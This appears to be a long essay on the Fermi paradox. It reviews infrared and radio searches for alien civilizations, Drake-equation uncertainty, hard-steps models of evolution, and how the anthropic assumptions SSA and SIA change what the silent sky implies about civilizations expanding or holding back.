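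Searches of other galaxies are therefore best at finding civilizations that fill their own galaxy and stay there, because those remain visible for as long as they last. Olson argues that a civilization able to run a whole galaxy would have the technology and the ambition to leave it. If he's right, we learn little from searching nearby galaxies that we couldn't already infer from the fact that nobody has come here from them. We learn more if something, perhaps dust, confines civilizations to the galaxies where they arose.

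### Heat from whole galaxies

A civilization that uses a lot of energy also has to get rid of it, mostly as heat. Wright and colleagues describe this as a balance, α + ε = γ + ν, with each term expressed as a fraction of the galaxy's starlight. α is the energy absorbed from starlight, ε is energy from other sources, γ is the heat given off, and ν is energy that leaves in some other form. If a civilization runs on starlight and gives off only heat, then α equals γ, and astronomers can infer how much starlight it uses from its infrared glow. Collectors near room temperature, about 300 kelvins, would glow most strongly at a wavelength of about ten micrometres. NASA's Wide-field Infrared Survey Explorer (WISE) mapped the whole sky at such wavelengths in 2010.

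The 2015 instalment of the Ĝ survey, with Roger Griffith as lead author, used WISE data on 100,000 galaxies and found none in which a civilization was using more than 85 percent of the starlight. The team treated each galaxy as if it contained only old stars and alien heat. Ordinary dust also glows in the infrared, so the method counts dust as alien heat and gives an upper limit on the starlight a civilization could be using. Fifty galaxies came out above 50 percent. They are probably full of dust and newborn stars, though the team hadn't checked this rigorously. A galaxy whose inhabitants used 40 percent of the starlight would have looked like another dusty galaxy. If it were as bright as the Milky Way, which emits roughly as much light as 30 billion Suns, its inhabitants would be using the output of 12 billion Suns.

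Two searches published in 2026 tested for lower levels of waste heat. *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (Huang, Tao and Zhang, 2026) calculates how much waste heat each of 19,617 galaxies could be emitting if all of its light at the longer WISE wavelengths were artificial. For the median galaxy, this limit was about 2 percent of the starlight of a galaxy like ours. To extend such limits to galaxies in general, the paper uses the standard rule that if you check N galaxies and find no civilization, you can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 3 in N have one. This rule follows from the earlier formula for the chance of silence, since e<sup>−3</sup> is about 5 percent. By this rule, at most one galaxy in 6,200 contains a civilization that turns 21 percent of a Milky Way's worth of starlight into heat at 300 kelvins.

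Wright and colleagues object that the 2 percent isn't a measurement of any actual galaxy, because Huang and colleagues divided the heat by the Milky Way's starlight instead of each galaxy's own. In a galaxy a tenth as bright, the same amount of heat would be 20 percent of the starlight. Huang and colleagues also removed galaxies whose colours suggested a feeding black hole or a burst of star formation, and a galaxy full of Dyson spheres could have the same colours. However, they report in the same paper that the bound hardly changes when they put those galaxies back.

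The newest Ĝ paper, from August 2026 with Olivia Curtis as lead author, covers only 129 galaxies but examines each much more closely. The team modelled each galaxy's stars, dust and central black hole from its brightness in 24 bands, from the ultraviolet to the infrared, and found that adding Dyson spheres didn't explain the data better for any of them. To measure what they would have missed, they added heat from simulated civilizations to the data and repeated the search. In elliptical galaxies, which mostly have old stars and little dust, they detected half of the simulated civilizations when the captured share of starlight was 4 to 5 percent, and all of them at 25 percent. Detection was harder in spiral galaxies like ours, where they found only about a fifth at 15 percent and half at about 20 percent.

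These tests show that failing to detect a civilization does not always exclude it. The search would have detected a civilization capturing a quarter of the light of one of those ellipticals, so we can exclude that case. In a spiral, it would miss four out of five civilizations capturing 15 percent of the light, so finding nothing favors their absence by a likelihood ratio of only 1.25. Across all 129 galaxies, the results show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 2.6 percent have civilizations capturing a quarter of the starlight. For civilizations capturing 5 percent, the limit is 14.6 percent.

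Radio searches of galaxies have also found nothing. *An Extragalactic Widefield Search for Technosignatures with the Murchison Widefield Array* (2024) reports no signals from 1,317 galaxies, down to a transmitter power of about 10<sup>22</sup> watts, a forty-thousandth of the Sun's output. *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025) estimates that at most one moderately large galaxy in a million has radio broadcasts as powerful as a whole galaxy's output. These are tight limits on broadcasting, but a civilization can expand without broadcasting.

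### Stars with too much infrared

Within the Milky Way, astronomers can look for Dyson spheres one star at a time. A partly enclosed star would be a little too dim in visible light and too bright in the infrared. In one of the older searches that Wright and colleagues list, Jugaku and Nishimura found no nearly complete sphere around any of 545 stars within about 80 light-years.

Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University, has searched much further. *Project Hephaistos I* (2022) limited how common spheres that capture at least a tenth of a star's light could be, out to about 16,000 light-years. The limits were weak except for nearly complete spheres, because young stars wrapped in dust look much the same. *Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) then searched about five million stars within 1,000 light-years and found seven candidates, labelled A to G. All are red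 dwarfs, and 7 to 17 percent of their total output was infrared light beyond what the star itself should emit.

The team argued that only a few of the seven were likely to be chance alignments with a distant galaxy, but most now appear to be. Radio observations in 2025 traced the infrared from candidate G to a galaxy with an active black hole, more than five arcseconds from the star. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, July 2026) compared the positions of the other six stars, and of three later candidates, with the centre of each infrared glow. Background objects clearly contaminated B and C. The evidence for contamination was suggestive for A and marginal for E, F and two of the later candidates. D and the third later candidate showed no obvious sign of it.

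That made D look like one of the strongest remaining candidates. The same month, however, *Project Hephaistos* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026) presented James Webb Space Telescope images of D and E. In each case, a dusty galaxy about one arcsecond from the star supplies the extra infrared. A Dyson sphere would be less than about a hundredth of an arcsecond across, far too small to appear as a second object. Five of the original seven candidates now have an ordinary explanation, and A and F are doubtful.

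Zackrisson and colleagues also explain what was wrong with the original estimate. The 2024 team calculated the risk of a chance alignment for the 200,000 or so stars that WISE had detected at its longest wavelengths, instead of for all five million. But WISE may have detected some of those stars at these wavelengths only because a background galaxy added to their light. Counting all five million makes the expected number of alignments 25 times larger. Even that isn't a proper estimate, because nobody has counted dusty galaxies this faint.

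Other candidates remain. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* mentions 54 stars with excess infrared that Contardo and Hogg reported in 2024. *An unresolved extreme warm infrared excess toward a nearby low-mass star* (September 2026) describes another. Its excess appears in every available exposure, but WISE can't separate the star from any galaxy almost directly behind it, and warm dust around the star could also explain the excess. Given what happened to the Hephaistos candidates, a galaxy or dust is much more likely.

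### What could still be there

The earlier calculations assumed that we would notice any expansion. That assumption is safe for civilizations in the Milky Way that rebuild every planetary system they reach, since they would have rebuilt ours, but poor for civilizations that spread thinly or use little energy.

The star surveys could easily have missed a thinly spread civilization. The five million stars in the Hephaistos sample are at most one in 20,000 of the Galaxy's total. If 1,000 stars scattered at random through the Milky Way had Dyson spheres, the chance that the sample included even one of them would be about 5 percent. A thousand Dyson spheres in another galaxy would not measurably change that galaxy's light. Travel between stars also seems to be easier than building on this scale. Wright and colleagues point out that our solar panels fall short of covering the Sun by a factor of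 about 10<sup>17</sup>, while our farthest probes fall short of the nearest star by a factor of only a few thousand. A civilization could therefore spread a long way before it visibly affected starlight, even if it made no effort to hide.

None of the galaxy searches would have found a civilization that used one percent of the starlight in a spiral galaxy like the Milky Way, even though that is the output of 300 million Suns. Brian Lacki pointed out in 2019 that a galaxy's brightest stars produce most of its light, while dim stars are far more numerous and last far longer. A civilization that wanted a lasting energy supply might therefore enclose the dim stars, which make up most of its galaxy's stars, and capture only a small part of the light, although Lacki expected this to give the galaxy odd colours.

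Cold collectors are also harder to find. The WISE searches cover heat between roughly 100 and 600 kelvins. At 50 kelvins the glow peaks near 58 micrometres, well beyond the longest WISE band at 22. Wright and colleagues recount that Lacki searched about three million galaxies and found none that was completely enclosed and radiating just above the temperature of empty space, but both searches could miss a partly enclosed galaxy at 50 kelvins. Cooling the collectors from 300 to 50 kelvins would take about 1,300 times as much radiating surface, but would raise the share of sunlight that an ideal engine can turn into work only from 95 to 99 percent.

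Some civilizations may have started too recently for us to see them. Light from a typical galaxy in Huang and colleagues' sample left it about 270 million years ago, so we can't see anything its inhabitants have done since then. But this delay is less than 3 percent of the age of a galaxy like ours, so it would hide most civilizations only if nearly all of them began to expand at about the same late date.

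## Estimating how many civilizations could have arisen

How much we can infer about motives from the silence depends on how likely it was, before anyone looked, that civilizations are rare. An average number of civilizations can't replace that probability. If the Galaxy is equally likely to have produced two million other civilizations or none, the average is one million, but the chance of an empty sky is still at least 50 percent.

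### The Drake equation

The usual starting point is an equation that the astronomer Frank Drake proposed in 1961:

n = R × f<sub>p</sub> × n<sub>e</sub> × f<sub>l</sub> × f<sub>i</sub> × f<sub>c</sub> × L

Here n is the number of civilizations in the Milky Way that we could detect at any one time. The table defines each factor and gives the range that Sandberg and colleagues use to roughly represent current knowledge.

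| Factor | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| R | Stars formed in the Galaxy each year | 1 to 100 |
| f<sub>p</sub> | Share of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| n<sub>e</sub> | Habitable planets per star that has planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| f<sub>l</sub> | Share of habitable planets where life begins | Almost 0 to 1 |
| f<sub>i</sub> | Share of those where intelligence evolves | 0.001 to 1 |
| f<sub>c</sub> | Share of intelligent species that become detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
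| L | Years for which they stay detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

Spahn and Teufl note that only three of the seven factors in the Drake equation can be observed. The equation also ignores distance and treats the number of civilizations as constant over time.

Drake had radio searches in mind, so his n differs from the abundance N, the number of civilizations whose expansion we would have noticed. A civilization that transmits for 10,000 years and then dies counts towards n only during those years, but if it sent out ships before dying, we might still see what they did. Suppose n is 1. If L is 10,000 years, a new civilization appears every 10,000 years on average, so about a million have appeared in the Galaxy's ten billion years, whereas if L is ten billion years, only about one has.

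### Why multiplying best guesses goes wrong

People usually multiply together a single best guess for each factor. Sandberg and colleagues use a toy model to show how misleading this can be. In the model, the chance that a star has a civilization is the product of nine factors. All we know about each factor is that it lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, we would then expect 100 civilizations, and the chance of finding none would be 3.7 × 10<sup>−44</sup>.

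"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" draws each factor at random from its range, multiplies the factors together, and repeats this many times. In about 21 percent of the runs, the galaxy had no civilizations.

Both calculations give an average of 100 civilizations. In the second, much of that average comes from a minority of draws in which most of the factors are high, and the highest possible draw gives 51,200. The median draw gives an expected number of only about nine, and about a quarter of draws give less than one. Multiplying the best guesses leaves out those low draws, which are the ones in which the sky is likely to be empty.

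### From the toy model to the Galaxy

Published estimates of n run from 0.0003 to 100 million. The historian Steven Dick complained that no other equation in science had produced such divergent answers. Sandberg and colleagues think the answers should diverge even more, because each author was too sure of the inputs. They repeatedly drew one published value at random for each factor and multiplied the values together. The median result was 100 civilizations and the mean was 53 million, but 30 percent of the results were below one civilization in the Galaxy, and 10 percent were so low that we would be alone in the observable universe.

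A collection of other people's guesses isn't evidence about planets, so they also set their own ranges. The origin of life has by far the widest. They treat it as a chemical accident that happens at some rate λ in each unit of suitable material, so that the chance of life on a planet with a volume V of that material, over a time t, is

f<sub>l</sub> = 1 − e<sup>−λVt</sup>

The time available for life to begin is uncertain by a factor of about 1,000, because the right conditions might last ten million years or ten billion. The volume in which it could begin is uncertain by at least 20 powers of ten, because life may need a thin warm film with concentrated ingredients instead of a whole ocean. The rate is even more uncertain. If life required a long molecule to reach a working arrangement by chance, it could take far longer than the age of the universe, whereas some unknown chemistry might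 produce it quickly. "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" models the expected number of origins per planet as a bell curve over powers of ten, centred on one, with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten.

That curve puts half its probability on life starting on most habitable planets and most of the rest on life starting almost nowhere. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) gives a separate reason to expect such a split, using the analogy of trying to dissolve an unknown compound in many identical beakers of water. The compound will probably dissolve in nearly all of the beakers or nearly none, because dissolving in half of them would require a solubility right at the margin.

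With these inputs, the mean of n is 27 million, but the median is 0.32. The first row of the next table gives the resulting chances that we are alone. Each later row shows these chances updated on a different description of the silence.

| What we take ourselves to have observed | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 52% | 38% |
| No civilization at 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 39% |
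| No civilization within about 60 light-years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy in 100,000 with most of its starlight captured | 66% | 54% |
| No settlement of our part of the Galaxy, ever | 99.6% | 85% |

The last row is much higher because its formula treats every civilization that arises as a settler. The 99.6 percent therefore can't help show whether civilizations want to settle, and citing it against convergence on restraint would be circular.

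### What is left for motives to explain

If there was a 38 percent chance, before anyone looked, that the observable universe contained no other civilizations, then seeing none needs no special explanation. Sandberg and colleagues complain that people took up theories about alien motives because they would explain the absence, without much independent reason to believe them. Those theories lose that support if the absence needs no special explanation.

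In the model, the silence mainly lowers our estimate of f<sub>l</sub>, the factor we know least about. Depending on the observation, the median of f<sub>l</sub> falls by a factor of between 7 and 10<sup>37</sup>, while the median of L falls by a factor of two at most. The estimate of f<sub>l</sub> changes most because a factor that we already know to within a narrow range can't fall far.

However, the model assigns no probability to civilizations converging on restraint. The lowest value it allows for f<sub>c</sub>, the factor that deliberate invisibility would lower, is 0.01, and universal restraint would need a value of practically zero. The calculation therefore shows that restraint isn't needed to explain the absence of visible civilizations, but it doesn't test whether civilizations do converge on it. Sandberg and colleagues say their conclusion could change if f<sub>c</sub> turned out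 to be radically uncertain, or if the uncertainty about the earlier factors shrank below seven powers of ten.

### Objections to the inputs

The estimate depends almost entirely on f<sub>l</sub>. Being alone in the observable universe requires an n below about 10<sup>−10</sup>. With every other factor at the bottom of its range, their product is 10<sup>−5</sup>, so f<sub>l</sub> must also be below 10<sup>−5</sup>. Someone who is sure that life begins on at least one habitable planet in a hundred, and who accepts the other ranges, must conclude that other civilizations exist somewhere in the observable universe. Sandberg and colleagues accept that f<sub>l</sub> alone can determine the result. Even with all the other factors at their most optimistic published values, they get a 32 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

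A critic can also object that the method is lopsided. Because f<sub>l</sub> can't exceed 1, more uncertainty about it only extends the lower end of the range. A newly proposed route by which life might start could therefore widen the range and make life look rarer, even though an extra route can only make life more likely. This is a fair reason to distrust the exact figure of 38 percent. But bringing the paradox back would require evidence that f<sub>l</sub> can't be tiny, and the possibility of helpful chemistry isn't such evidence. Proteins fold quickly in living cells because evolution selected ones that do. Before evolution, something else would have had to guide the search.

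The width of the curve is a judgment that affects the result. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* got 26 percent instead of 38 from what should be the same inputs. A difference of about that size would arise if one calculation took the spread of 50 in powers of ten and the other in powers of *e*, since 50 powers of *e* is only about 22 powers of ten. Max Tegmark favored a much wider spread. As *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (2016) recounts, he argued that we don't know the chance of intelligent life even to an order of magnitude and should spread our belief evenly over all orders of magnitude. With no lower limit on that chance, nearly all of our belief falls on values so small that we would be alone, so the conclusion comes almost entirely from the starting assumption.

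A more basic objection is that the model ignores the one civilization we know about. Daniel Whitmire argues in *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) that we should judge life on Earth by how probable it was beforehand, just as we would judge a coin that has landed heads many times by how probable that run was. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* applies this to the whole Drake equation. If the expected number of civilizations in the observable universe were below 0.051, the chance of even one would be under 5 percent, so the paper discards lower values, which reduces its figure from 26 percent to 2.4 percent.

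One weakness of the coin comparison is that nobody could have watched the Earth stay lifeless, whereas somebody could have watched the coin land tails. The limit also depends on counting only the planets we can see. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, find that our existence is evidence only against chances lower than about one in the total number of suitable sites. If the universe extends far beyond the part we can observe, that minimum could be low enough for us to be alone in the observable part. The self-indication assumption (SIA) would raise the estimates much more.

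### Hard steps

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that intelligent life must be rare, based on when humans appeared. We arrived about halfway through the Sun's ten-billion-year life. Carter saw no connection between the pace of evolution and the rate at which a star burns its fuel, so it would be a coincidence if evolution typically needed about as long as the Sun lasts. It probably needs either much less time or much more. If it needed much less, we should have appeared earlier in Earth's history, so Carter concluded that it needs much more. On nearly every planet, time runs out before intelligent life evolves. The few exceptions are planets where evolution was unusually fast but still took much of the available time.

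Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, set out the law behind this argument. A step is hard if it would usually take longer than the planet stays habitable. The chance of getting through one such step in time t is about t/τ, where τ is the average wait for it. For n hard steps in a fixed order, the chance is about

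t<sup>n</sup> / (n! × τ<sub>1</sub> × τ<sub>2</sub> × … × τ<sub>n</sub>)

A planet that stays habitable for twice as long has 2<sup>n</sup> times the chance of completing n hard steps. Among planets that complete them within their habitable time T, the last step happens on average with T/(n + 1) left. Carter believed that about half of Earth's habitable time was left, which suggests one hard step. In later models, Earth becomes uninhabitable in 1.0 to 1.9 billion years, well before the Sun dies. Having 1.0 billion years left out of 5.6 billion suggests four or five steps, and 1.9 billion out of 6.5 billion suggests two or three.

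The number of hard steps tells us little about how rare civilizations are. Hanson showed that planets where a civilization arises spend about equally long on each hard step, however hard it is, because the average waiting times cancel out when we consider only those planets. Suppose there are five steps, each with an average wait of ten times T, the time a planet stays habitable. About one planet in 12 million succeeds, and a galaxy with ten billion habitable planets gets roughly 800 civilizations. If each average wait is a thousand times T, the chance per planet falls to about 8 × 10<sup>−18</sup>, and the galaxy almost certainly gets none. Fossil records on the successful planets would look the same in both cases. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) argues that the Earth will stay habitable for longer than people thought, which implies fewer hard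 steps, but that even one step could be improbable enough to make intelligence extremely rare. The grabby aliens model, in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), builds on the same power law.

### The case against hard steps

The most popular candidates for hard steps are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals, and humans. Each seems to have happened only once, and the gaps between them average 840 million years and differ by no more than a factor of two or three, roughly as the model predicts. Writing in *Science Advances* in 2025, Mills and colleagues doubt that any of these steps was improbable.

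They argue, first, that an evolutionary step can look unique without having been unlikely. Other lineages may have taken the same step and died out. An amoeba called *Paulinella* took in a photosynthetic bacterium around 100 million years ago, repeating a merger that biologists had long thought happened only once, in the ancestors of plants and algae. We know of three living species descended from this second merger. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know about them. The first lineage to succeed may also have prevented others from following. Photosynthesis, for example, filled the air with oxygen and so destroyed the conditions in which life had begun.

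Their second argument is that humans arrived so late because oxygen took so long to build up in the air. Complex cells and animals need oxygen, and the air had almost none for the first half of Earth's history. People need at least 53 to 59 percent of today's level, which the atmosphere has reliably held for only about the last 9 percent of that history. An open fire needs about 88 percent of today's level. On this view, each step in evolution followed once conditions on Earth allowed it, so evolution itself was never slow.

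Earlier critics disputed Carter's assumption that the two clocks, the Sun's lifetime and the pace of evolution, are unrelated. *How Rare Are Extraterrestrial Civilizations and When Did They Emerge?* shows that the near match between them needn't imply that civilizations are rare. *Galactic Punctuated Equilibrium* (2009) argues that the clocks don't run at fixed rates, because outside events can disrupt biospheres across the Galaxy.

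These objections remove an argument that civilizations are rare, but they don't show that civilizations are common. Mills and colleagues say they haven't falsified the hard-steps model. Their alternative requires that oxygen ordinarily rises on planets with life, and nobody knows whether it does. If the rise of oxygen on Earth was a fluke, the hard step is geological instead of biological, and N is just as small.

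### How quickly life began

The Earth had oceans 4.4 billion years ago, and the oldest fossils are 3.7 billion years old. In 2002 Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis used this early start to estimate, with 95 percent confidence, that life has more than a 13 percent chance of starting on a suitable planet. Brewer (2008) replied in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* that the early start is some evidence that life is common but doesn't rule out that it started only once in the history of the universe. The 2002 estimate depended heavily on its starting assumption. If you treat every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then before you consider any evidence you have assumed odds of 999 to 1 that life starts on at least one planet in a thousand.

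There is also a selection effect. If intelligence usually takes about four billion years to evolve, observers will exist only on planets where life began early. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, allows for this by calculating the lowest odds that the dates can give in favor of a fast origin over a slow one. For the dates considered here, these odds equal the lifespan of the biosphere divided by twice the time life took to appear. With a lifespan of 5.3 billion years, the 3.7-billion-year-old fossils give odds of about 4 to 1. A 2024 study put the last common ancestor of all living things at 4.2 billion years ago, only 200 million years after the oceans formed, which raises the odds to 13 to 1.

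Thirteen to one is strong evidence by the standards of this subject. Suppose it counts equally against every slow rate in Sandberg and colleagues' probability curve, which puts half its weight on slow rates. That half shrinks to about 7 percent, and the probability that we are alone in the observable universe drops from 38 percent to about 5 percent. If we use that 5 percent as the probability of rarity, the silence raises the probability that superintelligent agents converge on restraint from 10 percent to about two-thirds.

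I would not lean on that result, and neither would a careful reader of the rocks.

The estimate of when the common ancestor lived is recent and may not hold up, as Kipping acknowledges. With the fossils alone, the chance that we are alone is about 16 percent instead of 5. He also warns that planets like the early Earth may be rare. An early start for microbes is not evidence that complex cells or intelligence evolve easily. The calculation assumes that intelligence evolves on at least one in a thousand planets with life, and anyone less confident of that should restore much of the probability of rarity that the calculation removed.

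Life's early start on Earth also doesn't distinguish one slow rate of origin from another. Brewer and colleagues show that, below a certain rate, the dates fit a one in a thousand chance of life on a planet as well as a one in 10<sup>40</sup> chance. *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (2011) had also found the dates consistent with an arbitrarily low chance of life. *Cometary impacts an unlikely pathway towards the origins of life on Earth* (2026) cites analyses that favour between 0.001 and 1,000 origins per billion years. Even the lowest of those rates would put life on about one habitable planet in 200 within five billion years, but that lower limit has to come from the prior because the dates alone can't supply it.

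### Discoveries that would change the estimate

Finding a second, independent origin of life in the solar system would change the estimate most. If life starts on one suitable planet in ten billion, the chance that it also started separately on a given neighbouring planet is one in ten billion. Finding it there would rule out nearly all low values of f<sub>l</sub>, and the selection effect wouldn't apply, because we would exist whether or not Mars had microbes. But rocks travel between Mars and the Earth, so Martian microbes with our genetic code would probably share our origin.

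Such a find would raise the probability that civilizations are common, which would make the silence stronger evidence about motives. But the improbable step could still be the evolution of complex cells or intelligence. The atmospheres of distant planets could help identify which steps are hard. Mills and colleagues expect signs of life to be rare on Earth-like planets if the origin of life is hard. If the hard part is photosynthesis or the build-up of oxygen, many planets should show signs of life but few should have oxygen. If there are no hard steps, oxygen should be common on the older planets. Fossils of a second, unrelated line of complex cells would also be evidence for a large N.

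Finding lifeless planets would lower the estimate only slowly. If astronomers could establish that 1,000 Earth-like planets were all lifeless, they could be 95 percent confident that life starts on fewer than three in a thousand. In a galaxy with ten billion habitable planets, that would still allow up to 30 million with life.

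## Deciding how to reason from our own existence

If an expansionist civilization had rebuilt the Solar System two billion years ago, humans would almost certainly never have evolved. Any species that asks Fermi's question must have evolved somewhere that no other civilization had taken. Every species like ours may therefore find its home untouched, whether expansion is rare or common. Similarly, everyone on a train will say they caught it, however many people missed it. In that case, the earlier calculations treated an observation we were bound to make as evidence about how common expansion is.

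### What survivors could still see

This objection applies to the fact that nobody has taken over our planet, but less well to the fact that we see nobody elsewhere, because we could see some expanding civilizations before they reached us. How many we could see depends on how fast they expand.

Light from a new expansionist civilization spreads outward in a growing sphere. If the civilization's frontier moves at a fraction v of the speed of light, it fills a sphere with v times the radius and so v³ times the volume. Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, uses this ratio to divide up the expansions whose light could have reached us by now. On average, a share v³ of them would have reached us as well, and the remaining 1 − v³ would be visible but still on their way. The share still on their way is 87.5 percent at v = 0.5, 27 percent at v = 0.9, and 3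 percent at v = 0.99.

So if expansion were common, most surviving species would see it coming if it were slow but not if it were fast. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* uses this selection effect to estimate how fast civilizations expand, and finds that speeds below about a third of light speed fit our empty sky poorly. Within the Milky Way, though, the effect is strong even for slow ships, because nearly every expansion that began here would have finished by now, and the species that might have watched it would not exist.

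In the earlier worked example, the silence raised the probability of restraint from 10 to 13.7 percent, because a thousand civilizations that expand by default would almost never leave a silent sky. But if species like ours exist only under silent skies, they would observe silence on every hypothesis, so the probability of restraint stays at 10 percent. Default expansion would leave very little room for species like ours, though, so perhaps our existence is evidence against it. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA) differ on whether we can use that evidence.

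### One coin and two assumptions

In *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, Xu explains the difference with a thought experiment that goes back to John Leslie and Nick Bostrom. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, each alone in a numbered room. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand. You wake up in one of the rooms, knowing all this, and wonder how the coin landed.

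Under SSA, you reason as if you were a random draw from the people who actually exist. Somebody would exist to be drawn either way, so waking up isn't evidence about the coin, and the chance of tails is still 50 percent. Then you see that your room is number 7. After heads, everyone has a number that low, but after tails only one person in a hundred does, so the chance of tails drops to about 1 percent.

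Under SIA, you first weight each outcome by the number of people it creates, which is a thousand for tails and ten for heads. That makes tails 99 percent likely before you look at the number. Seeing a 7 then shifts the odds a hundredfold towards heads, which brings the probability of tails back to 50 percent.

| | Chance of tails on waking | Chance of tails after seeing number 7 |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 50% | 1% |
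| SIA | 99% | 50% |

The second column leads to the main difficulty for SSA, the doomsday argument, which replaces the room number with your place in the order of human births. Suppose there will be either 100 billion humans in all or 100 quadrillion, and you are among the first 100 billion. Under SSA, being so early favours the short history by a million to one, even though you have learned nothing about wars, diseases or asteroids.

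Reasoning from the fact that one exists is usually called *anthropic*, and Bostrom invented an odd case to test it. Adam and Eve know that if they have a child, they will have billions of descendants. They firmly resolve to have one unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. Adam can then simply wait and expect the deer, since otherwise he would be one of the first two people out of billions. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that every view except SIA leads to conclusions like this. Bostrom defends the reasoning by arguing that any sound way of using probabilities will mislead a few people in unusual positions. The reply is that Adam's expectation is unreasonable, whether or not it turns out to be wrong.

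SSA has a second difficulty, which matters more for interpreting the silence. You have to choose a reference class, the set of people you could have been. Suppose the class is civilizations at about our stage. If expansion is fast, all of them see a silent sky, and we learn nothing from the silence. Now suppose the class also includes everyone in expansionist civilizations, each of which holds a million times as many people as one that stays at home. The share of people who live at our stage is then only about one in 500,000 if half of all civilizations expand, one in 10,000 if one in a hundred expands, and everyone if none does. With the worked example's starting probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, our early stage makes restraint more than 99.9 percent likely before anyone has looked at the sky. There is no agreed way to choose between the two classes.

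SIA needs no reference class, and it cancels the doomsday argument the same way it cancels the effect of the room number. Its main difficulty comes from the first column of the table. In Bostrom's story of the presumptuous philosopher, physicists have two equally good theories of the universe. One implies a trillion trillion observers and the other a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between the theories when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is a trillion times more likely. SIA implies that the philosopher is right. If the experiment then came out against the larger universe, the philosopher would have to suspect that the equipment was faulty.

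*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* holds that this case is a weak objection to SIA, while others reject SIA outright because of it. Both assumptions lead people to confident conclusions about the physical world without observing it, so neither side can easily cite this problem as a reason to prefer its own assumption.

Stuart Armstrong has proposed a way around the dispute called anthropic decision theory. It replaces the question of what to believe with the question of what to do, given that everyone in your position will do the same. In the coin example, suppose that each person names a probability for tails and is penalized by the square of the error. If you want the lowest average penalty per person, you should say 50 percent, as under SSA. If you want the lowest total penalty, you should say 99 percent, as under SIA, because a mistake after tails is repeated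 a thousand times. On this view, the choice between SSA and SIA depends on whether you care about the average or the total. *Anthropics and Fermi* applies the idea to aliens and concludes that intelligent life elsewhere has no single well-defined probability.

### The worked example under SIA

In the earlier example, civilizations were either rare, with no others near enough to notice, or common, with a thousand others. Under SIA, you multiply each starting probability by the expected number of civilizations in our position, with a silent sky, instead of by the chance of silence. If civilizations are rare, that number is one. If they are common, it is 1,001 multiplied by the chance that all the others stay quiet.

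For restraint, this gives 0.1 × (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1,001) = 30.1. For default expansion, the common case adds almost nothing, so the result is still 0.42. For mixed motives, it is 0.21. Dividing each result by their total gives the last column.

| Behaviour | Before | After silence, ordinary updating | After silence, under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion by default, f = 0.5 | 60% | 57.5% | 1.4% |
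| Mixed motives, f = 0.01 | 30% | 28.8% | 0.7% |
| Convergence on restraint, f = 0 | 10% | 13.7% | 97.9% |

Under SIA, the same silence and the same starting views make restraint about 98 percent likely instead of 13.7 percent. Ordinary updating raised the probability that civilizations are rare from 70 to 96 percent, but under SIA it falls to about 2 percent, because a universe with few civilizations contains few observers like us. If civilizations aren't rare, restraint is the only hypothesis in the example that can explain the silence.

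That result depends on the example, though, because any other cause that leaves civilizations common and quiet would gain just as much. If we split the 10 percent equally between restraint and a technology that destroys every civilization before it can expand, each ends at about 49 percent. SIA favours a universe full of civilizations that reach our stage and then stay invisible, whether or not their values are the reason.

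Xu based the essay on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, who has published a calculation of this kind with his own illustrative figures. Shulman starts with a 20 percent chance that intelligence is common and visible, 5 percent that it is common but invisible, 5 percent that it is common but destroys itself, and 70 percent that it is rare. We see no civilizations in the sky, which rules out the first possibility.

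| Possibility | Before | After silence | After silence, under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common and visible | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Common but invisible | 5% | 6.25% | 50% |
| Common but self-destroying | 5% | 6.25% | 50% |
| Rare | 70% | 87.5% | 0% |

Shulman's invisible aliens need not share any values either. In one of his examples, self-copying probes force everyone to stay hard to see. In another, dust between the stars might shred even slow starships. Convergence on restraint would therefore make up only part of that 50 percent.

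### How common could expanders be?

The worked example allowed only two abundances, none or a thousand, and default expansion might get more weight at some number in between. Under SIA, the weight of an abundance N is roughly N × e<sup>−Nf</sup>. The first factor represents the number of civilizations in our position, and the second is the chance that no one else has expanded. The product rises with N, peaks at N = 1/f, and then falls quickly toward zero.

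The best abundance is therefore two if half of all civilizations expand, 100 if one in a hundred does, and a million if one in a million does. The height of the peak grows in the same proportion, so a smaller expanding share always allows more observers like us. When f is zero, only the number of places where civilizations can arise limits N.

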